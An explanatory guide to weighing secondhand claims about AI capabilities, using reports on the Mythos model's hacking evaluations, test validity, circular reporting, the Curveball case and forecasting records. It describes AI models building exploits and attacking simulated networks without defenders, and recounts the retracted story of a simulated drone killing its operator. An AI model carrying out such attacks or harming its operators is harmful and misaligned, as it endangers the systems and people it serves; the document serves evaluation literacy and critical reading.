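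Even the number of confirmed flaws can vary by source. Mythos found 271 previously unknown security flaws in Firefox 150, according to The Decoder. But Expert Insights pointed out in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the official advisory credited Claude with only three listed flaws. Both numbers could be right, since one entry in an advisory can cover many flaws, but a headline writer could use either.

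Finding flaws may also have little practical effect. David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the industry, told Fortune (2026) that his field had never had trouble finding flaws and already left many unfixed.

"Exploited" means the model used a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. That could be crashing or running any program the attacker likes. A model might also exploit a flaw in a copy with some protections removed but fail against the version people use.

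"Broke into" means gained access to a particular system. This may take several exploits in a row, or none at all if the attacker has a stolen password. Where the attacker started also matters. AISI gave Mythos access to the simulated network at the outset, so the test didn't show whether the model could get in from outside.

When a story uses a strong verb, a reader can ask whether the reported evidence would be any different if a weaker verb were the accurate one. This test applies to Warner's "broke into", because the official who spoke to the Associated Press described only finding flaws.

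### Whether the test supports the claim

Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers sets out three questions: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. To show that a model has specialized scientific knowledge in general, a test would also need to cover other fields and include open-ended questions. A high GPQA score provides hardly any support for the claim, made by some developers, that a model has graduate-level reasoning abilities.

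The guide divides the third question into five kinds of validity. The questions below paraphrase the guide, and the examples show how a test can fall short on each kind.

| Validity | Question | How an AI test can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | A test of "hacking ability" includes only flaws in web browsers |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an established measure? | The models with the best coding scores do no better when experienced engineers review their work |
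| Construct | Does the test measure the ability it is meant to measure? | The model remembers a published solution |
| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | Nobody is defending the network that the model attacks |
| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the result? | A school adopts an essay grader for its high average accuracy, but it marks down students writing in a second language |

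Memorization is a problem for construct validity. Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic asked Mythos to exploit known flaws in Linux, the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. This is one reason they prefer to test models on finding previously unknown flaws, which a model can't have memorized.

### What "72% of the time" meant

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, told his audience that the model could turn a flaw in Firefox into a serious attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The figure was accurate, but its meaning depended heavily on the test.

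Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic then built a test around the old version. It gave each model 50 categories of crashes that Opus had discovered, along with a copy of the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. This copy lacked the sandbox that normally confines an attack, as well as other defenses. The model had to choose a promising crash and develop it into an exploit that could copy a secret file. Each model made five attempts from each category, or 250 in all.

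Mythos fully succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times, Carlini and colleagues reported. But almost every success relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without them. The system card shows the percentages only in charts, which hugobowne, in *Section 3*, transcribed. Dividing them into full and partial success gives:

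| Result for Mythos | All crashes | Without the two flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Partial control | 11.6% | 80.8% |
| No progress | 16.0% | 14.8% |

Critics called Wiblin's statement misleading. It did not mention the missing defenses, the dependence on two flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, or the drop to 4.4%. The model might also have seen information about those flaws in training.

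In his reply in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated the model's skills at 50%. He kept the comparison between Mythos's 181 full successes and Opus's two, but withdrew his description of "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He noted that iPhones are very hard to attack, that Anthropic hadn't released enough information to confirm such a broad claim, and that a model might find serious flaws in a system without being able to combine enough of them to get in.

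The critics were right about the conditions, but neither 4.4% nor 72% is Mythos's true success rate. Recognizing the most useful flaw was part of the task, and a real attacker would look for it too. Opus had the same two flaws available and almost never managed to use them. Without those flaws, Mythos still gained at least partial control in 85% of its attempts, about as often as with them.

The 181 successes behind the 72% figure mostly show that Mythos could exploit the same two flaws repeatedly. The figure is most misleading if read as the share of Firefox's flaws that Mythos could exploit. Across both versions of the test, Anthropic counted only four distinct flaws that Mythos used to gain full control, compared with one for Opus. An accurate summary would be that, when given known crashes in an old copy of part of Firefox that lacked the browser's main defenses, Mythos reliably picked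 the best flaws and built working exploits, which its predecessor could rarely do.

Some of the objections don't apply to a later test, ExploitBench. Outside researchers built it from 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and left the standard protections on. Mythos gained full control with 16 to 18 of the flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with one or two. These flaws were also already known, so remembering them from training could still have helped the models.

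### What outsiders concluded about Mythos

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Mythos also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzles at that level.

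AISI said that its test networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have triggered an alarm. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. The claim about weakly defended networks rates a 1 on the Admiralty scale because AISI tested the model itself. In April, the claim that Mythos could defeat a well-defended network rated a 3.

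Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and about exploiting them. It combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure skill at building exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

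Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 organizations that used it, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for this work, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

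Security experts joined the argument in June, after the government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Nearly 150 people had signed it by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quoted the letter as saying Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good". Many signers said they regularly used other models for such work.

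The letter and Anthropic's description of a leap in ability can both be true, because a model can be the best at something without being the only one that can do it. The signers wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to emphasize what other models could do. Their expertise makes the letter good evidence that other models were useful for this work. It is much weaker evidence about the size of Mythos's lead, because the signers were describing their general experience rather than a test that gave each model the same task and budget.

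### When tests understate a model

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or only one attempt, rather than because it lacks the ability.

Companies have sometimes tested their models too weakly and then used the results as evidence of safety. In Anthropic's tests, a model scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks. The same model had earlier scored 0.51 in tests by METR, an independent evaluator, though the two setups weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

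These examples involve older models, but limits on tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and time still lower some results in 2026. AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected more tokens to improve it further. The outside testers' results on hacking and AI research in Anthropic's system card are only lower bounds, and the AI research tests severely limited the model's time.

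A reported failure can also go out of date quickly. In its April evaluation, AISI said that Mythos couldn't complete a second simulated network, which represented industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) says that AISI reported in May that a newer version had completed this network in three of ten attempts and the first network in six of ten. The model hadn't necessarily improved in the meantime. Epoch AI explained that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger one since April 7. Some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used the weaker one.

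In other ways, the criticism fits 2026 reports less well. Mythos solved every puzzle on one standard hacking test in all ten trials, so better methods couldn't have raised its score. Anthropic also called Mythos its most capable model for hacking and restricted access to it, rather than using weak results to argue that the model's hacking skills were safe.

Tests are now often too easy to rule anything out. Anthropic concluded that Mythos couldn't yet automate AI research to the degree that would trigger its safety threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with Mythos, which didn't seem close to replacing senior researchers. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check it by looking at a score.

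### Claims that carry their own check

Some claims come with evidence that anyone can check, so the speaker's reliability hardly matters. Carlini and colleagues arranged a delayed check for flaws they couldn't yet safely describe. They published a hash of each unreleased document, a short code computed from its contents. Finding another document with the same code is practically impossible, so once Anthropic releases the original, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the document describes a serious flaw, or even that it contains anything. But a company would be unlikely to volunteer for this check if it expected to fail.

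A stronger example is the origin of some numbers behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet. The NSA supplied these numbers, called seeds, for a US standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. According to rumor, they came from English sentences, perhaps a joke about giving two employees a raise. In 2023, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* listed five seeds and offered $12,288 to anyone who could show how the NSA had made them.

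Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gave the answer in October. The NSA had used an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. Anyone can run the same procedure and compare its output with the published seeds. Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result, as he wrote in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

A chance match is too unlikely to take seriously. Each seed is one of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible numbers. Even if someone tried every second of the 1990s as a starting time in a million different generators, the chance of matching a particular seed by luck would be about 2 in 10³⁴.

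The match shows where the seeds came from, whatever Anthropic had to gain from the announcement. It makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, though someone could in theory have run the generator many times and kept the results that suited them. Readers can't use the seeds to check Anthropic's further claim that Claude needed less than half an hour.

In the same month, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer program had verified every step, so nobody has to trust OpenAI or its model on the logic. People still had to confirm that the statement the program checked was the one mathematicians cared about. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

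The proof solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The other half was still open in late November, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, so a headline saying AI had solved the whole problem would have been wrong. The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind the proof. A proof checker can't settle how much of the achievement was the AI's, because it tests only whether each step follows from the ones before.

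## When several reports count as one

Readers can rarely check a claim about AI as directly as a proof, so they usually look for a second source. Ten articles quoting Warner on Mythos count as one piece of evidence about the model, because they all rely on what he said at one hearing. The additional articles only help confirm that he said it, which the recording already shows.

Independent corroboration is support from a source who did not learn the claim from the first source or from the same place the first source did. In circular reporting, one report returns through several channels and people mistake it for several reports. Suppose an engineer privately guesses that his company's new model could run a whole research project. A friend repeats this to a blogger, an investor reads the blog and tells a reporter, and the reporter writes that "people close to the company" expect it. The engineer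 then reads the article and becomes more confident, although he was its only source.

### Copies, briefings and separate observers

An article that copies another adds no evidence unless its writer also checked the claim. Many news sites publish stories from agencies such as Reuters unchanged, so one reporter's work can appear in hundreds of places.

Accounts from several people who heard the same briefing are stronger evidence than several copies of one person's account. If three senators had heard Rudd describe the Mythos test and all remembered the words "broke into", Warner would be less likely to have misheard him. But Rudd could still have been wrong, no matter how many people heard him correctly.

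Suppose a briefer makes a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Each listener reports the claim 90% of the time if the briefer made it, and 30% of the time if he said something weaker. If the listeners' errors are independent, one report has a ratio of about 1.9, two matching reports 2.8, and ten almost 4. No number of listeners can raise the ratio above 4, which is what the reader would get from hearing the briefer directly.

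People who watched the same test can corroborate each other about what happened in it, but their agreement doesn't correct the test's flaws. If a simulated network had no working alarms, five honest observers will all report a successful attack that might have failed on a real network. A second team that builds its own test provides better evidence of what the model can do in general.

Readers can have trouble telling whether two findings were made separately. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings in a joint statement, so the only evidence outsiders have that the work was separate is one document that both companies approved.

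### Finding the common origin

Links and attributions are the quickest clues to whether reports share a source. "First reported by" usually means that the writer is relying on another outlet, so the reader should check that outlet's report. A newspaper that writes "two people told this newspaper" is claiming that it spoke to sources itself. "Confirmed" could mean either, and the reader needs to know who confirmed which part, because an official may confirm that a test took place without confirming its result.

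Publication times also help identify reports that share a source. If five articles appear in the hours after an exclusive, they are probably based on it. If five appear in the same minute, the reporters probably had the same press release or attended a briefing with an agreed publication time.

Putting an unusual phrase from a report in quotation marks and searching for it often turns up the earliest version of the report. Matching quotations may only mean that several reporters listened to the same speech, but matching sentences outside the quotations suggest copying.

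Shared mistakes are an even better sign that reports aren't independent. Independent accounts can agree because they accurately describe the same event, but they seldom contain the same error. Two outlets gave the date of Warner's hearing as the date of the Mythos test, most likely because one had copied the other or both had used the same faulty account.

None of this works well for anonymous sources. One official can talk to three newspapers, and each can truthfully report that it has its own source. The reporters may not know that they share one, because they all protect the official's name. Even sources who are clearly different people, such as "a White House official" and "an engineer at the company", may have read the same memo.

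### How much a possible copy is worth

A reader who can't tell whether the second report copies the first has to allow for both possibilities. Let *d* be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, its source makes the claim with probability *h* when the claim is true (the hit rate) and probability *f* when the claim is false (the false-alarm rate).

A copy repeats the first report whether or not the claim is true. Once the first report is out, the probability of the second is therefore *d* + (1 − *d*)*h* if the claim is true and *d* + (1 − *d*)*f* if it is false. Dividing one by the other gives the second report's likelihood ratio:

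[*d* + (1 − *d*)*h*] / [*d* + (1 − *d*)*f*]

With *h* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.2, an independent second report has a ratio of 4. If there is a 75% chance that the second report is a copy, its ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The last column below is for a reader who started at 20% and moved to 50% after the first report, which had a ratio of 4.

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate after both reports |
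|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 75% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The ratio cannot exceed 1/*d*, however good the second source is. Suppose a newspaper has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so that its own reporting has a ratio of 90. A 10% chance that it copied the story cuts the ratio to about 8. For a source this good, finding out whether its reporters did their own work is more useful than measuring its reliability more precisely.

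The error grows quickly with the number of reports. A reader who starts at 20% and treats ten reports as independent, each with a ratio of 4, will multiply the odds by about a million and end up practically certain. If nine of the ten are copies of the other one, the probability should be 50%.

The formula assumes that people copy true and false claims equally often, but some editors make a few calls before repeating a rival's story. If an outlet copies 75% of true claims but only 50% of false ones, the ratio rises from 1.19 to about 1.6. A careful newspaper that repeats a story therefore deserves some weight, but a site that repeats everything deserves hardly any.

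### Why people count copies

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice when several reports share one source. They gave 240 Americans invented news articles about Japan's economy and asked how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 100, that the economy would keep improving. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. Average agreement was 15 points higher than in the first group when the four optimistic articles cited different experts, and 13 points higher when all four cited the same expert.

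The participants had generally noticed who the articles cited, since they could pick out the names afterwards. They might have assumed that each of the four journalists had vetted the expert, so the researchers repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax policy. The increases were almost the same, 12 points for separate sources and 11 for a single one.

In another version, the researchers first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they had separate sources or a single source. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and the rest chose a single source. Even among those who chose separate sources, the difference between the two kinds of agreement (20 points against 14) could have been due to chance. That comparison involved only about 80 people, so it may have missed a real but modest difference.

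People did much better with a story about a bear on a school campus. Belief rose by 23 points when several students said they had seen it, but by only 4 when several articles cited the same student. Readers apparently understand that repeating an eyewitness's account doesn't create more eyewitnesses. "The model got into the network" resembles the bear sighting because it describes an event someone could have witnessed. "The model is a threat to the banks" is more like the economic forecast, so readers may be more likely to count copies of it as separate evidence.

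More repetition may also make people more careful. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten mock social media posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. After four posts, citing one expert repeatedly had raised confidence about as much as citing four different experts. Over the next six, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts but leveled off among those who saw the same one. Connor Desai and colleagues also cite a study by Alister and others in which only 23% of participants consistently favored independent sources.

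Some participants in this research said that an expert must be especially credible if so many outlets cited them. This is reasonable if each outlet chose the expert independently, but not if the outlets copied one another.

Formal methods don't necessarily help. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, has analysts list possible explanations in columns and evidence in rows, rate how well each item fits each explanation, and add up the inconsistencies. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, tested it on people playing analysts. Those who used it tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were fully independent. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) found that making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

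The table's layout may be part of the problem, because a copied report gets its own row and is counted again. The technique also offers no guidance on evidence that isn't independent. Someone using such a table for AI news could give each original source a single row that also lists every outlet that repeated it.

Readers can also double-count one another's opinions. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) points out that forecasters' estimates are usually correlated. Suppose three people who each started at 50% now think there is a 70% chance that a claim is true. If they all read the same article, the group's estimate should stay at 70%. If each has separate evidence, the three pieces together justify about 93%. The opinions alone don't show which case applies, so *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues,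 2025) argues for combining the evidence behind them.

### How one source carried an assessment

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied heavily on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who said the country had mobile factories for making them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the official US inquiry published in 2005, describes how this happened.

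A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused to let American officers see him. It passed what he said to a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch considered itself a "conduit" and did not try to vet him.

Three other sources supplied one report each about mobile facilities, and analysts treated these as corroboration. The Pentagon branch declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but didn't withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another of the three took back his statement in 2003, after the invasion. Analysts also found that some things were where Curveball had said. A CIA officer objected before the war that this showed only that he had been to the place, not that he knew of any weapons work.

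The agencies' estimate nevertheless attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". This was literally true, but Curveball had supplied about 100 of the reports and no other source had supplied more than one. The head of a CIA division had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence. Curveball's reports about biological weapons also made some analysts who had doubted that Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons more confident that it did.

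The commission noted a similar danger in the president's daily briefings, where a "daily drumbeat" of reports from one source could look like confirmation. After the war, investigators found no mobile weapons factories, and in May 2004 the CIA formally judged that Curveball had made up his story.

Counting the sources correctly might not have prevented the mistake. The commission mostly blamed analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq, which made them too willing to believe Curveball. But it also thought a more accurate description of the sources would have shown senior officials how little evidence there was. When a story about an AI model cites "multiple sources", readers can similarly ask what each one contributed. One person may have supplied the whole account while the others confirmed only that the model exists.

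### When reports do support each other

A second report on the same subject can still add evidence. In the July hack, Hugging Face had evidence from the systems under attack, and OpenAI could examine what its own models had done. OpenAI had five days to read Hugging Face's account before giving its own, so the two weren't fully independent, but together they are much stronger evidence of the attack than either alone.

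Differences in detail between reports can be a sign that each source had separate access to the event. Suppose two people describe a test in which a model broke into a simulated bank. One says it took "most of the afternoon" and the other says about three hours, and they disagree about which account it opened first. Honest witnesses often differ in this way, while identical accounts would suggest that the two had compared notes. But if they disagreed about whether the model got in at all, the contradiction would weaken the claim.

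Differences between two reports don't prove that they are independent, because retelling can also introduce differences. A correct detail that was missing from the first report is better evidence of independence. If the second witness mentions that the model wasted an hour attacking a printer, and the test logs later confirm it, she can't have learned that from the first witness's account.

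## How often past claims have proved right

When no independent party has confirmed a claim, the reader's estimate depends mostly on her prior and the source's record. She should base both on actual results where they exist. The general pace of AI progress is a good place to start, because a claim that fits the trend needs less support than one far ahead of it.

### Checking a claim against the trend

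The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

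At this pace, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. Suppose an employee says that an unreleased model completes 50-hour software tasks half the time. The trend would take public models from 27 hours to 50 in a little over three months, so the claim is unsurprising if the company's internal models are a few months ahead. A claim of 500 hours would put the model about 15 months ahead, so it would need much stronger evidence.

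The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. METR has to estimate how long people need for each task, sometimes from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those estimates, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's task times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress. If the estimate is 27 hours, 50 hours is within that margin, but 500 is far outside it.

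Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Even a forecaster who knows the trend well can be wrong within weeks. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, was already about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. She raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to her first forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show which forecast was better.

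The trend also applies only to certain kinds of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. One extrapolation put the time horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours for an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring neat tasks that a computer can mark. A claim about a well-specified programming task can be compared with METR's trend, but for a claim that a model "does an engineer's job", the companies' internal figures are a better starting point.

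### How 18 months of forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts from the past 18 months with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He covers his own predictions and those of AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. He made five formal forecasts on a panel he joined in August 2025. Three results fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two showed much faster progress than he had expected. He judged his earlier, looser predictions more informally.

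| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
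| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd had been more optimistic about both than most of the panel.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

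Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done pretty well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, 18 months later. Amodei's forecast was too early, and even the later figure covers only one company.

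Todd's five misses in the same direction are not five separate pieces of evidence, because if AI progress speeds up, forecasts of test scores, time horizons and revenue will all tend to be too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and he attributes much of his error to this.

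Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the score on a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points but were fairly close on most of the other benchmarks. Most of the forecasters Todd looked at were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

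Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. A 2023 analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, cites a July 2021 review of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated it. The recent record is a good reason to expect fast progress, but a reader shouldn't automatically adjust every forecast toward faster progress.

### Prominent claims that failed

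Unlike forecasts, many secondhand claims are about something that has supposedly already happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. He had rank and relevant expertise, so many readers would have given him a B. But that grade would have depended on his having seen or been briefed on a real test, and none had taken place.

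In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved no more than about 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used much more computing power, a different version of the model and an earlier set of problems, so its number wasn't necessarily false. Anyone who expected the released version to score 25% was wrong, but the best models reached about 41% by the end of 2025.

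In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had done a useful literature search that found solutions other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

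Three months later, AI systems solved problem 728 on the list "more or less autonomously", according to the mathematician Terence Tao. This doesn't make Weil's post correct, but it shows why a false claim about one model is weak evidence about what the next one can do.

### Doubted claims that held up

In November 2023, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a powerful discovery. It also reported that some staff thought a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, might be a breakthrough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, urged people to ignore "the deluge of complete nonsense about Q*".

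Reuters reported in July 2024 that the project had been renamed Strawberry. That September, OpenAI released the result as o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and was far better at mathematics than its predecessors. The staff's excitement was justified, so that part of the story counts as a success. The reported warning to the board remains unsettled because a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

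In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Former medalists had marked the answers for OpenAI, and the contest's organizers had not checked its methods. The mathematician Terence Tao said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods in advance. Public models had also done poorly on the same problems. But OpenAI published its proofs for mathematicians to read, and two days later Google DeepMind announced that the contest's own markers had given its model the same score, 35 out of 42.

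A forecast that critics dismiss can also prove right. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Companies sometimes support a correct claim with bad evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with year-old scores for GPT-4. Chan found that OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4 beat Claude on more than half of the tests both had taken. Based on his own use of the models, he still thought Anthropic was right that Claude was slightly better. He reached the opposite conclusion about Google's PaLM. Google had said PaLM outperformed all publicly available models on many language tasks, but researchers generally came to think an earlier OpenAI model was more useful.

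### A measured base rate from merger rumors

These cases don't show how often such claims are true, because they are famous for being surprising. Ahern and Sosyura measured accuracy more systematically for one kind of insider news, rumors of company mergers. In *Rumor Has It*, they collected 501 rumors that the press published between 2000 and 2011 and traced each to the first article that reported it. Within a year, 167 of the target companies (33%) had received a public bid.

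The figure depends heavily on what counts as accurate. Only 16% of the rumors came true within a month, 15% named the right bidder, and 8% did both. Someone scoring AI news also needs to define accuracy beforehand, for example by deciding whether a newspaper's claim that a company will release a model "within weeks" counts as accurate if the release comes five months later.

About 92% of the articles relied on anonymous sources, but some rumors were much more accurate than others. Rumors were more often right when the article named a price or said that talks were at an advanced stage. They were also more often right when the reporter was older, had a journalism degree or specialized in the target company's industry. Rumors came true less often when they were about famous companies or when the article used many words like "maybe" and "appears". Newspapers have an incentive to print weaker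 stories about famous companies, and the same may be true of stories about OpenAI.

Investors didn't fully account for these differences. The average target's shares rose 4.3% on the day of the rumor, then fell 1.4% over the next ten days.

The 33% figure may not apply to AI. Ahern and Sosyura would count an accurate report of merger talks as a failure if the talks later collapsed. A claim that an existing model can do something is already true or false when the article appears, so the equivalent rate for AI could be higher. A takeover bid is also a public event with a date, while a company may never reveal what its internal model could do. AI improves so quickly that a false claim may look true a year later, as Weil's almost did. The merger figure is a better guide to rumors about a company's plans, such as a release date, than to claims about a model's abilities.

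### Scoring a source with few results

Most people who talk about unreleased models have made only a few claims that anyone could check. A reporter who has been right three times out of four has a raw score of 75%, but one more mistake would reduce it to 60%. A source with a single correct claim would score 100%, and it would be absurd to take that score literally.

A simple remedy is to add two imagined successes and two imagined failures to every record. With *s* correct claims out of *n*, the score becomes

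(*s* + 2) / (*n* + 4)

For the reporter with three right out of four, this gives 5/8, or about 63%. The imagined results matter less as the real ones accumulate:

| Record | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| No settled claims | None | 50% |
| 1 right out of 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 right out of 4 | 75% | 63% |
| 30 right out of 40 | 75% | 73% |

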